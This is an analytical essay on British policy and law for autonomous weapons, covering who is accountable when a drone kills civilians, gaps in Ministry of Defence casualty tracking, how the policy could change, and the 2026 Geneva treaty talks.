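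The main argument for holding the commander responsible is that releasing an unpredictable weapon is itself a choice she can answer for. Sparrow partly agrees. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can reliably predict what it will do, he thinks using it may be enough like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. His argument is about machines that choose targets for reasons of their own, so that orders influence their actions but don't determine them. He regarded the autonomous weapons of 2007 as similar to other long-range weapons.

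The launcher-hunting drone is in the same category as the artillery, because its software compares an image score with a threshold and has no reasons of its own. So Sparrow's argument, as he stated it, doesn't apply to the weapons Britain is most likely to buy in the next few years.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent idea of the weapon. The objection has some force. If a machine really makes its own decisions as people do, it is hard to see why we couldn't blame it. If it doesn't, the decisions belong to the people who built it and sent it out. Sparrow answers that a machine could fall between these two cases, as child soldiers do. They make real decisions but are too young to bear responsibility for them, and the adults who send them into battle don't fully control them. The example arguably supports the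 objection, since most people blame those adults.

Sparrow argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy, and that no foreseeable weapon will. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this, but the disagreement matters little here, because an army that retrains or scraps a faulty drone is maintaining its equipment rather than punishing it.

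Some philosophers propose a "blank check", under which a senior person agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. The ministry's rulebook, JSP 936, similarly requires teams to record who is accountable for a system. The relatives would at least know who is accountable. This works well enough for apologies and resignations, but jailing someone for a death they could neither control nor foresee is the unfairness Sparrow warned about.

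Keeping human approval would not close the responsibility gap either. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a pilot who relies on a computer to label friends and enemies may not be to blame if the labels are wrong. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide whether to authorize a strike. The recommendation, which has a confidence score of 0.94, comes from an ally's AI system, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Commanders in that position have to answer for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". An officer who sets limits for a drone hours before launch may be in a better position to take responsibility than this commander.

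### A family in a farm truck

British law gives a more definite answer, though not a very comforting one. Suppose an officer releases the launcher-hunting drone within its approved limits, the software misidentifies a farm truck as a launcher, and four civilians die in a strike that nobody approved or could have stopped.

*Jurisdiction to Try International Crimes* (Howarth, 2023) lists four statutes under which the Crown Court can try such crimes. One covers torture and another covers Nazi-era crimes, which leaves the Geneva Conventions Act 1957 and the International Criminal Court Act 2001.

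Under the 2001 Act, a war crime normally requires "intent and knowledge". The officer meant to launch the drone, but she didn't mean to kill the family. She could still have intended their deaths in the legal sense if she was aware that they "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The word "will" makes this a demanding test. In the invented figures used earlier, one in seven of the objects the software accepts at the stricter confidence threshold is a truck. An officer who knows this is aware of a serious risk that civilians will die, but she doesn't know that they will.

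If a general orders thirty such flights and every one ends in an attack, he should expect the drones to hit about 26 launchers and 4 trucks, and the chance of hitting at least one truck is about 99%. He knows that civilians will die, even though no officer under him knows that her own flight will kill any. That knowledge alone doesn't make him a war criminal. Prosecutors would also have to prove, for example, that he knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage, which would be difficult if the attacks destroyed 26 launchers.

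The 1957 Act may apply a little more widely, because it covers "wilful" attacks on civilians, and many lawyers think that includes recklessness. An officer who ignored a warning that the road was full of farmers would be much more likely to be convicted than one who had checked. Military law also makes it an offense to perform a duty negligently. The maximum sentence of two years is a small penalty for four deaths, but this may be the most realistic charge for an officer who was merely careless.

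#### Could her superiors be guilty instead?

Under the *International Criminal Court Act 2001*, commanders are responsible for offenses their forces commit as a result of the commanders' failure to control those forces properly. The standard for commanders is lower than for the officer. In the parallel Scottish law, which the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* reproduces, it is enough that the commander "should have known" about the offenses and did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures".

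But this rule applies only if somebody under the general's command has committed a war crime. A drone can't commit one, and on these facts the officer hasn't either, so the rule doesn't apply to the general, however careless he was. It would apply if officers were deliberately releasing drones over markets and he ignored the reports.

This is a real gap, but it comes from how the statute works and doesn't depend on machines having wills of their own. Parliament could narrow the gap by creating a specific offense of recklessly releasing an autonomous weapon.

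#### What Britain would have to answer for

The state is easier to hold responsible. Additional Protocol I makes each state "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and liable to pay compensation for breaches if the case demands it. Releasing the drone is such an act, whatever the software did afterwards. It is enough to show that Britain broke a rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions, without proving criminal intent.

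If the ministry installed an update without testing it, Britain could be responsible for the four deaths even if no individual was guilty of a crime. If everyone took proper care and the software made a rare mistake, there may have been no breach. The ministry could still pay the family, but it would not have to.

State responsibility therefore fills much of the gap that matters to relatives, but only if the state can establish what happened and has a way to compensate them. Britain is poorly prepared for this. According to the Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), which summarises an independent consultant's review, the ministry has not updated its redress procedures for contemporary operations and handles cases one by one.

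### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

A separate objection is that using a weapon to kill people, including enemy soldiers, wrongs them if no person considered whether they should die. This objection would remain even if there were always someone to blame. It applies mainly to weapons that pick out individual people, not to guns that shoot down missiles.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made the best-known argument that a human being should decide to use lethal force and take on the moral weight of each life lost. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he argued that handing the decision to a machine removes the moment of deliberation. Sparrow (2016) makes a related argument in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy soldiers, or even express disrespect.

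The usual reply is that armies have for centuries killed people without anyone considering each victim individually, as when a gunner shells a trench or someone steps on a mine. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow, calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

Arguing that autonomous weapons are no worse than anti-personnel mines does little to defend them. Sparrow had already argued in his 2007 paper that such mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Britain has banned them, though mainly because they go on killing civilians after a war.

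Artillery is a better comparison. One possible difference is that a shell is aimed at a place, while the drone singles out a particular man because his shape and rifle match a pattern. It is not obvious why this is worse for him, and a sniper singles people out too. But the sniper sees the man and can decide not to fire. This chance of mercy is probably the most valuable thing the objection identifies, though the drone removes it only where a person would really have looked. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male also gives him very little consideration.

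The objection therefore counts against letting software choose individual people as targets, but not conclusively. Its weight depends on how much worse it is to die without anyone having considered you, and people may reasonably disagree about that. But it is hard to believe that the objection outweighs a large difference in how many people die.

### What if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

According to Queen Mary University of London, supporters of autonomous weapons make the moral case that they would make war more precise, dispassionate and humane. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge. Suppose that 100 strikes with human approval kill 10 civilians by mistake and 100 strikes without it kill 6. An army that insists on approval so that there is someone to blame then lets four more civilians die, which would be hard to justify to their families.

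Nobody seems to have published figures like these for a weapon that attacks people, and Airwars investigated early American military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The argument would be powerful if the figures were real and the conditions were the same.

Accuracy per strike is also the wrong measure if the number of strikes changes. If the army in the example carries out 300 strikes because strikes have become much easier, 18 civilians die instead of 10. This is a realistic worry, because McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, warn that AI already proposes targets faster than people can properly check them. The Queen Mary article argues that these systems can also erode moral restraint. A supporter could answer that more strikes might end the war sooner, but that claim would need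 evidence too.

Armies can also get some of the benefit without removing the person. The Cove describes an Australian proposal for "minimally-just autonomy", an ethical minimum under which a weapon must be trained to recognize and avoid protected objects and signs of surrender. Engineers could let software veto a strike that a sergeant has approved, for instance if it detects a red cross on a roof, without letting it choose targets. This would prevent some human mistakes while still letting her catch some of the software's. A software veto doesn't help when jamming has cut her off, so the case for letting an accurate machine decide alone is strongest where the alternative is a less accurate weapon, not a person with a working link.

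### Would anyone find out?

Britain has to know when its strikes go wrong before it can compare machines with people or hold anyone responsible. Its record of tracking this is poor. In 2021 Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a London research charity, asked the Ministry of Defence how many civilian casualties were linked to British military activity over the previous 20 years. The ministry replied that the information was "not held", according to Byline Times' *Ministry of Mystery* (2021).

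By early 2021, the ministry estimated that its air campaign against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria had killed about 4,000 enemy fighters. It has admitted to killing one civilian in the campaign, a motorcyclist who crossed the path of a drone's missile in March 2018. Neither the United States nor the Syrian groups that monitor airstrikes had a record of a coalition strike in the area that fitted the description, according to the London Review of Books' *Benefit of the Doubt*.

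AOAV later compared the ministry's reports on nine RAF strikes between March 2016 and March 2018 with American military records and other sources, and concluded that the strikes had probably killed at least 26 civilians and perhaps 32. The US-led coalition had judged the reports of civilian deaths credible in eight of the nine cases, according to the BBC's *UK airstrikes on IS may have killed 26 civilians, charity says*. The ministry replied that it had examined all the available evidence, including mission data from every strike, and had found no evidence of civilian deaths in these cases.

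Much of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. Byline Times reports that Britain wants "hard facts", while the US military accepts credible local reports and judges whether civilian deaths are more likely than not. For three British strikes, the Americans recorded 15 civilians killed and the Ministry of Defence recorded none. Certainty is rarely possible when nobody can inspect the site, so Britain's standard almost guarantees a low count. A minister came close to conceding this in 2019, when he told MPs that the ministry had evidence of only one civilian casualty but was not claiming to have caused only one.

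In its defense, the ministry told MPs, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Military Operations*, that it investigates any credible report of civilian harm and that its practices are among the most robust and transparent in the world. The consultant's review found that care for civilians is deeply embedded among the people who plan British strikes. They watch a target for long periods, involve lawyers and deliberately make cautious estimates of the harm. According to the review, these methods have helped avoid mass-casualty incidents. This is a good reason to think that British strikes kill relatively few civilians, but not that they have killed only one.

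The same review confirms much of AOAV's criticism. The Ministry of Defence has no central register of incidents or allegations and no systematic record of why it dismissed allegations. Its targeting policy doesn't define who should investigate or how. Older systems for tracking casualties "have fallen into disuse", which the review attributes to how rarely harm occurs. That reasoning is partly circular, since an organization that doesn't track harm will tend to find that it is rare. In January 2026 a tribunal let the ministry withhold documents about the motorcyclist from Airwars but criticized the "absence of any published" procedure, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*.

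The consultant recommended a tracking system and formal procedures for investigations. In April 2026 officials were still preparing advice to ministers. In November, AOAV's Iain Overton cited the failure to record civilian harm as one of the concerns about Britain's plans for more automated targeting (*Autonomous military targeting*, 2026).

Strikes without human approval would make the problem worse, because the person who might have refused a strike is also the most likely witness to it. Most of the nine strikes that AOAV examined came to light because coalition military personnel raised concerns, and most of the coalition's analysis relied on video from the aircraft. A one-way drone that has lost its link has no crew watching and sends back no video, and the explosion destroys anything the drone recorded.

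The army could replace some of that evidence by sending another drone to film the site afterwards and by storing the software version, the limits and the last images received before the link failed. The Cove suggests a similar record for every strike that AI recommends. These records would also determine who can be blamed, because if nobody counts how often the drone hits farm trucks, the next officer to release it can truthfully say she did not know.

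## Who can change the policy, in Britain and by treaty

Parliament never voted on the 2022 standard, and ministers could replace it without a vote. Governments direct the armed forces under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that passed from the monarch to ministers and mostly need no act of Parliament. The standard is a published statement of how the ministry intends to use those powers. A defense secretary who wanted a different one would probably consult the prime minister and the Foreign Office, because Britain has described the standard to the UN, but no statute requires this. JSP 936 is even easier to change because it is an internal rulebook that officials can revise.

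The law is much harder to change than the policy. The main war crimes are set out in the Geneva Conventions Act 1957 and the International Criminal Court Act 2001, and only Parliament can repeal those acts. Britain could leave Additional Protocol I, but its withdrawal would not take effect for at least a year, or longer if Britain was at war when the year ended.

| Change | Who could make it | Would the public find out? |
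|---|---|---|
| Let the launcher-hunting drone strike without approval in one operation | Ministers and commanders, through the rules of engagement | Probably not |
| Loosen JSP 936 | Ministry officials | Only if the ministry published the new edition |
| Replace the 2022 standard | The defense secretary | Probably, but Parliament would not have to vote |
| Write a rule on human control into law | Parliament | Yes |
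| Leave Additional Protocol I | The government, perhaps only with Parliament's consent | Yes |

### What could change in secret

Rules of engagement are orders that tell troops when they may use force and against what. Normally, ministers approve them for each operation and the government doesn't publish them. On a tense border, the rules might require the sergeant to approve every strike by the drone. Once a war began, a short amendment could let it attack any rocket launcher inside a named strip. Both versions could satisfy the 2022 policy, so the ministry would not have to change any public document. The public doesn't normally see the legal review or the project team's records either.

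Ministers could publish the general rule on who approves attacks and keep secret only the details an enemy could exploit, such as how close to a hospital British drones may strike.

The courts offer a little protection. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. The same principle should apply if secret orders allowed a drone to attack without limits, because the 2022 policy calls that unacceptable. It would not apply to the amendment in the example, which the policy allows. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess military operations, and someone would have to learn about the secret orders before challenging them in court.

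Parliament's role is limited. Since the Iraq war of 2003, governments have usually let the House of Commons debate a decision to go into combat beforehand, but this is only a custom, and the government bombed Syria in 2018 without a prior vote. When MPs do vote, they decide only whether Britain should fight, so the vote doesn't settle whether a drone may choose which target to hit.

Members can ask questions and hold debates. On 5 June, within a week of the Financial Times story, the Archbishop of Canterbury secured a Lords debate on AI and society. Baroness Helic used it to warn that autonomous weapons might mark a threshold comparable to the arrival of nuclear weapons, according to UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026). Ministers have to answer such speeches but don't have to act on them.

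Parliament could give itself a stronger role. It has to renew the law on the armed forces at least every five years, and members could use a renewal to add a provision on autonomous weapons. A full statutory rule would be hard to write well, because even "humans must choose the targets" would ban automatic fire from Phalanx. It would be much easier to write a duty to notify Parliament when the policy changes. Since the end of 2023, American law has required the Pentagon to tell the defense committees in Congress within 30 days when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. A British version could cover changes to the 2022 standard and JSP 936, and could let a few members see the relevant rules of engagement in private. Ministers could still end human approval of each strike, but they would have to notify Parliament.

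### The review of drone regulations

On 20 February 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence invited evidence for a review that the government began that month, giving companies and other interested parties three weeks to respond. It mainly sought evidence on "safety-related and operational regulations", from development and testing through to deployment. It excluded procurement rules because other reviews already covered them. The review does not cover who chooses targets, and none of its six questions mentions targeting or human control.

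The review could still affect the subject indirectly. The ministry asked for examples of any other "process, policy or regulation" that adds time or cost, and a drone maker could easily have named JSP 936. The stated aim is a regulatory environment "as permissive and simple as possible", and an official pursuing that might well see a requirement to analyze the human role in every mode as a burden. The call for evidence also gave companies a rough definition of autonomous systems, as ones that can "sense, decide, and act" with some independence, although ministers had refused to give Parliament an official definition of autonomous weapons.

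Luke Pollard's later answers support the narrow interpretation. On 8 July he told MPs that the ministry wanted to reform regulation "to ease the burden on industry", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing MPs told* (2026). He also pointed to the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies could run certain tests under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. A company might use one to test a drone's unsupervised mode on an empty truck without waiting for full clearance. That would make the ability Carns wanted cheaper to build, but would not give any commander permission to use it.

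Work on uncrewed boats is similar. In *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*, Allison (2026) quotes Pollard describing the regulations for these boats as a "health, safety and environmental framework". Such rules can specify how an armed boat avoids a ferry, but a rule on who approves its missile launches would belong elsewhere.

The ministry doesn't seem to have published the review's conclusions. The review will matter a good deal more to this debate if it recommends exempting some projects from JSP 936.

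### New frameworks and missing advisers

The standard is more likely to change through the new frameworks on responsible AI that the Defence Investment Plan promised in June. By early December, no such framework or other new policy on autonomous weapons seemed to have appeared. A framework could tighten the standard, for instance by requiring a person to select every human target, or loosen it by accepting very wide limits as sufficient control. Officials could present either change as guidance on how to apply the 2022 text, and journalists might not notice it.

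Outside advisers have had little chance to influence the drafting. The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel last met in December 2025, and the expert group that replaced it had not met by mid-November 2026. In between, Carns made his remark, the government published its investment plan and the ministry presented its slides on automated targeting to industry. The old panel could advise but not veto. Its members were informed outsiders whose job was to ask awkward questions, and ministers have gone almost a year without such a group.

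### Who is in charge now

Carns is now an ordinary MP with no formal say over the policy. He and the defense secretary, John Healey, left the government on 11 June, and Dan Jarvis took over the department, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial appointment* (2026). Carns and Healey had resigned over defense funding, and their resignations helped to bring down the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July. Burnham's whips offered Carns a job in another department, but he turned it down because the argument over funding was "not yet settled", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM continues to build ministerial team*.

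The government's list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) names Wes Streeting as defense secretary, the third person to hold the post in about six weeks. Pollard and Lord Coaker stayed on as ministers of state, and Louise Sandher-Jones and Calvin Bailey as junior ministers. Sandher-Jones, a former Intelligence Corps officer, has held Carns's old job as armed forces minister since June, according to her official biography, *Louise Sandher-Jones MP*.

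None of the five appears to have publicly repeated Carns's call for the ability to take the human out of the loop. Probably the best sign of continuity is that Pollard is still in government, since he told Parliament in April that the ministry rules out weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. But that assurance is compatible with ending human approval of each strike. Healey is now chancellor and in charge of the budget, so the new government may have more money for autonomous weapons than the old one.

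### Does Burnham's promise cover weapons?

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees, that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham was not talking about drones with image classifiers, though the statement would cover them if taken literally.

In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, asked about companies that use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". The phrase here means that no engineer is directing the research, and doesn't refer to approving attacks. Burnham replied by quoting a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

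Burnham proposed four guardrails, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

He wants other countries to agree to these as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The official account deals with companies, cyberattacks and public services, but doesn't mention weapons or the Ministry of Defence.

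Ministers might want to keep weapons out of it because some weapons could not meet the first guardrail, which requires that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". A crew supervising Phalanx can do that, at least for a few seconds, but nobody can do it for a Brimstone missile searching a valley or for the drone once its link has failed. If the guardrail applied to weapons, Britain would have to keep a human at least on the loop, which is stricter than the 2022 policy, and stop using one of Brimstone's modes. If the government had intended such a large change, it would surely have told its own armed forces first.

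The remarks are therefore no evidence that military policy has become stricter. But critics can quote them, and other G20 governments may ask why Britain doesn't apply to its missiles a rule it recommends for chatbots. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which would be a sensible place to work out an answer, but the government has not said that it will deal with weapons.

Burnham's military agreements point towards more autonomy. In September, a month after his agreement with Ukraine, he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, partly to help the two countries' forces work together. Cole and Wilkinson report anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" that might let Washington disable technology British forces depend on. A promise to keep humans in control does not address that worry, because the people controlling the switch would be American.

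### What the public thinks

Good evidence on British opinion is scarce. Semafor's item on the Financial Times story included a chart of views on AI and human control of weapons in Britain, the United States, Canada, France and Germany. The accompanying text doesn't give the percentages, the question, the sample size or the pollster, so the chart is little help in judging what voters would accept.

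The wording of survey questions is especially important here, because "AI weapons" covers both a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts soldiers, and many people would accept the first and reject the second. Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries, including Britain, for the Stop Killer Robots campaign at the end of 2020. Roughly three in five opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. That figure is an average across all the countries, and it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed opinions in either direction.

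Few people seem to be paying attention. Bailey's petition on Parliament's website, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, asked the government to support a treaty. It opened on 16 October and in early November had 212 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a written government response. The count is better evidence of how widely the petition was publicised than of what people think, but ministers who changed the policy quietly would probably face little immediate protest.

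### The treaty talks in Geneva

A treaty could restrict Britain more firmly than its own policy does. The obvious place to make one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than a decade, but the 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal.

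Most proposals would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest in much the way the Red Cross wants. Many supporters also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as the Red Cross does.

The ban on targeting people would make the most difference for Britain, because the 2022 policy does not rule out such targeting. The restrictions on other weapons look a lot like the operational parameters that British policy already accepts, so Britain could probably agree to them and still let the drone attack launchers without a sergeant's approval.

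The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. According to Jurist, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots reported their backing under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

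*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final days. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put all of its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and that mention had been removed.

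The expert group now has a mandate to draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it should be a binding protocol until the drafting is complete.

The change of verb is probably less of a setback for supporters of a treaty than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. Unlike that committee, the CCW group doesn't know what kind of document it is writing, and Russia or the United States can still veto a protocol at the end. Løvold's view that the outcome gives the two powers what they wanted seems closer to the truth than the Swiss conference chair's description of it as a "significant step forward".

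### Where Britain stands

Britain's position at the conference is hard to establish. The conference works by consensus, so there is no record of votes, and neither Løvold nor Jurist mentions what the British delegates said. Russia and the United States took most of the blame, which made it easier for any government with doubts about a treaty to keep them private.

Britain's earlier statements suggest that it is one of those governments. In 2024 it refused to define autonomous weapons, partly because it feared that a definition would lead to a treaty. On 12 October 2026, five weeks before the conference, an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 20 October (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). She mentioned a UN resolution on military AI that Britain had co-sponsored, work with NATO, and the international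 REAIM meetings on responsible military AI, whose declarations are voluntary. She said the aim at the UN was to build "understanding of opportunities, risks and practical risk-reduction measures". She did not mention the Geneva conference or binding rules.

At the UN General Assembly, where the majority decides, Britain voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024. They passed by 152 votes to 4 and 166 to 3. These votes are weak evidence that Britain supports a treaty, because the resolutions called for a report and further consultations and were not binding.

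Even a binding protocol would apply to Britain only if Britain joined it. The government would have to lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the Commons could delay ratification repeatedly by objecting. MPs therefore have more power over a new treaty than over the 2022 standard.

### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments that had lost patience with consensus talks have done this before, writing a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and another banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, in 2008. Britain joined both, although the United States, Russia and China did not.

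The cluster munitions treaty shows how quickly a British position can change. The Ministry of Defence had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions, but in May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give them all up. In 2010 Parliament passed an act that made it a crime to use them. A later defense secretary would have to persuade Parliament to repeal that act to bring the weapons back, but could replace the 2022 standard by publishing a new one.

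This would be harder to do for autonomous weapons. An inspector can recognize a cluster bomb, but a software update could allow the same drone to attack without the human approval it needed before. Carns's argument would also be stronger than it was for cluster bombs if British forces expected to face large numbers of autonomous drones from a country outside the treaty. But a treaty that banned only weapons that target people would let Britain keep its missile defenses and its launcher-hunting drone, the weapons for which that argument is strongest.

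Any agreement reached in Geneva is unlikely to bind Britain soon. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, so a text that the expert group finished in 2028 would probably not be in force before 2029. The ministry plans to deliver the Digital Targeting Web before then, in 2027.
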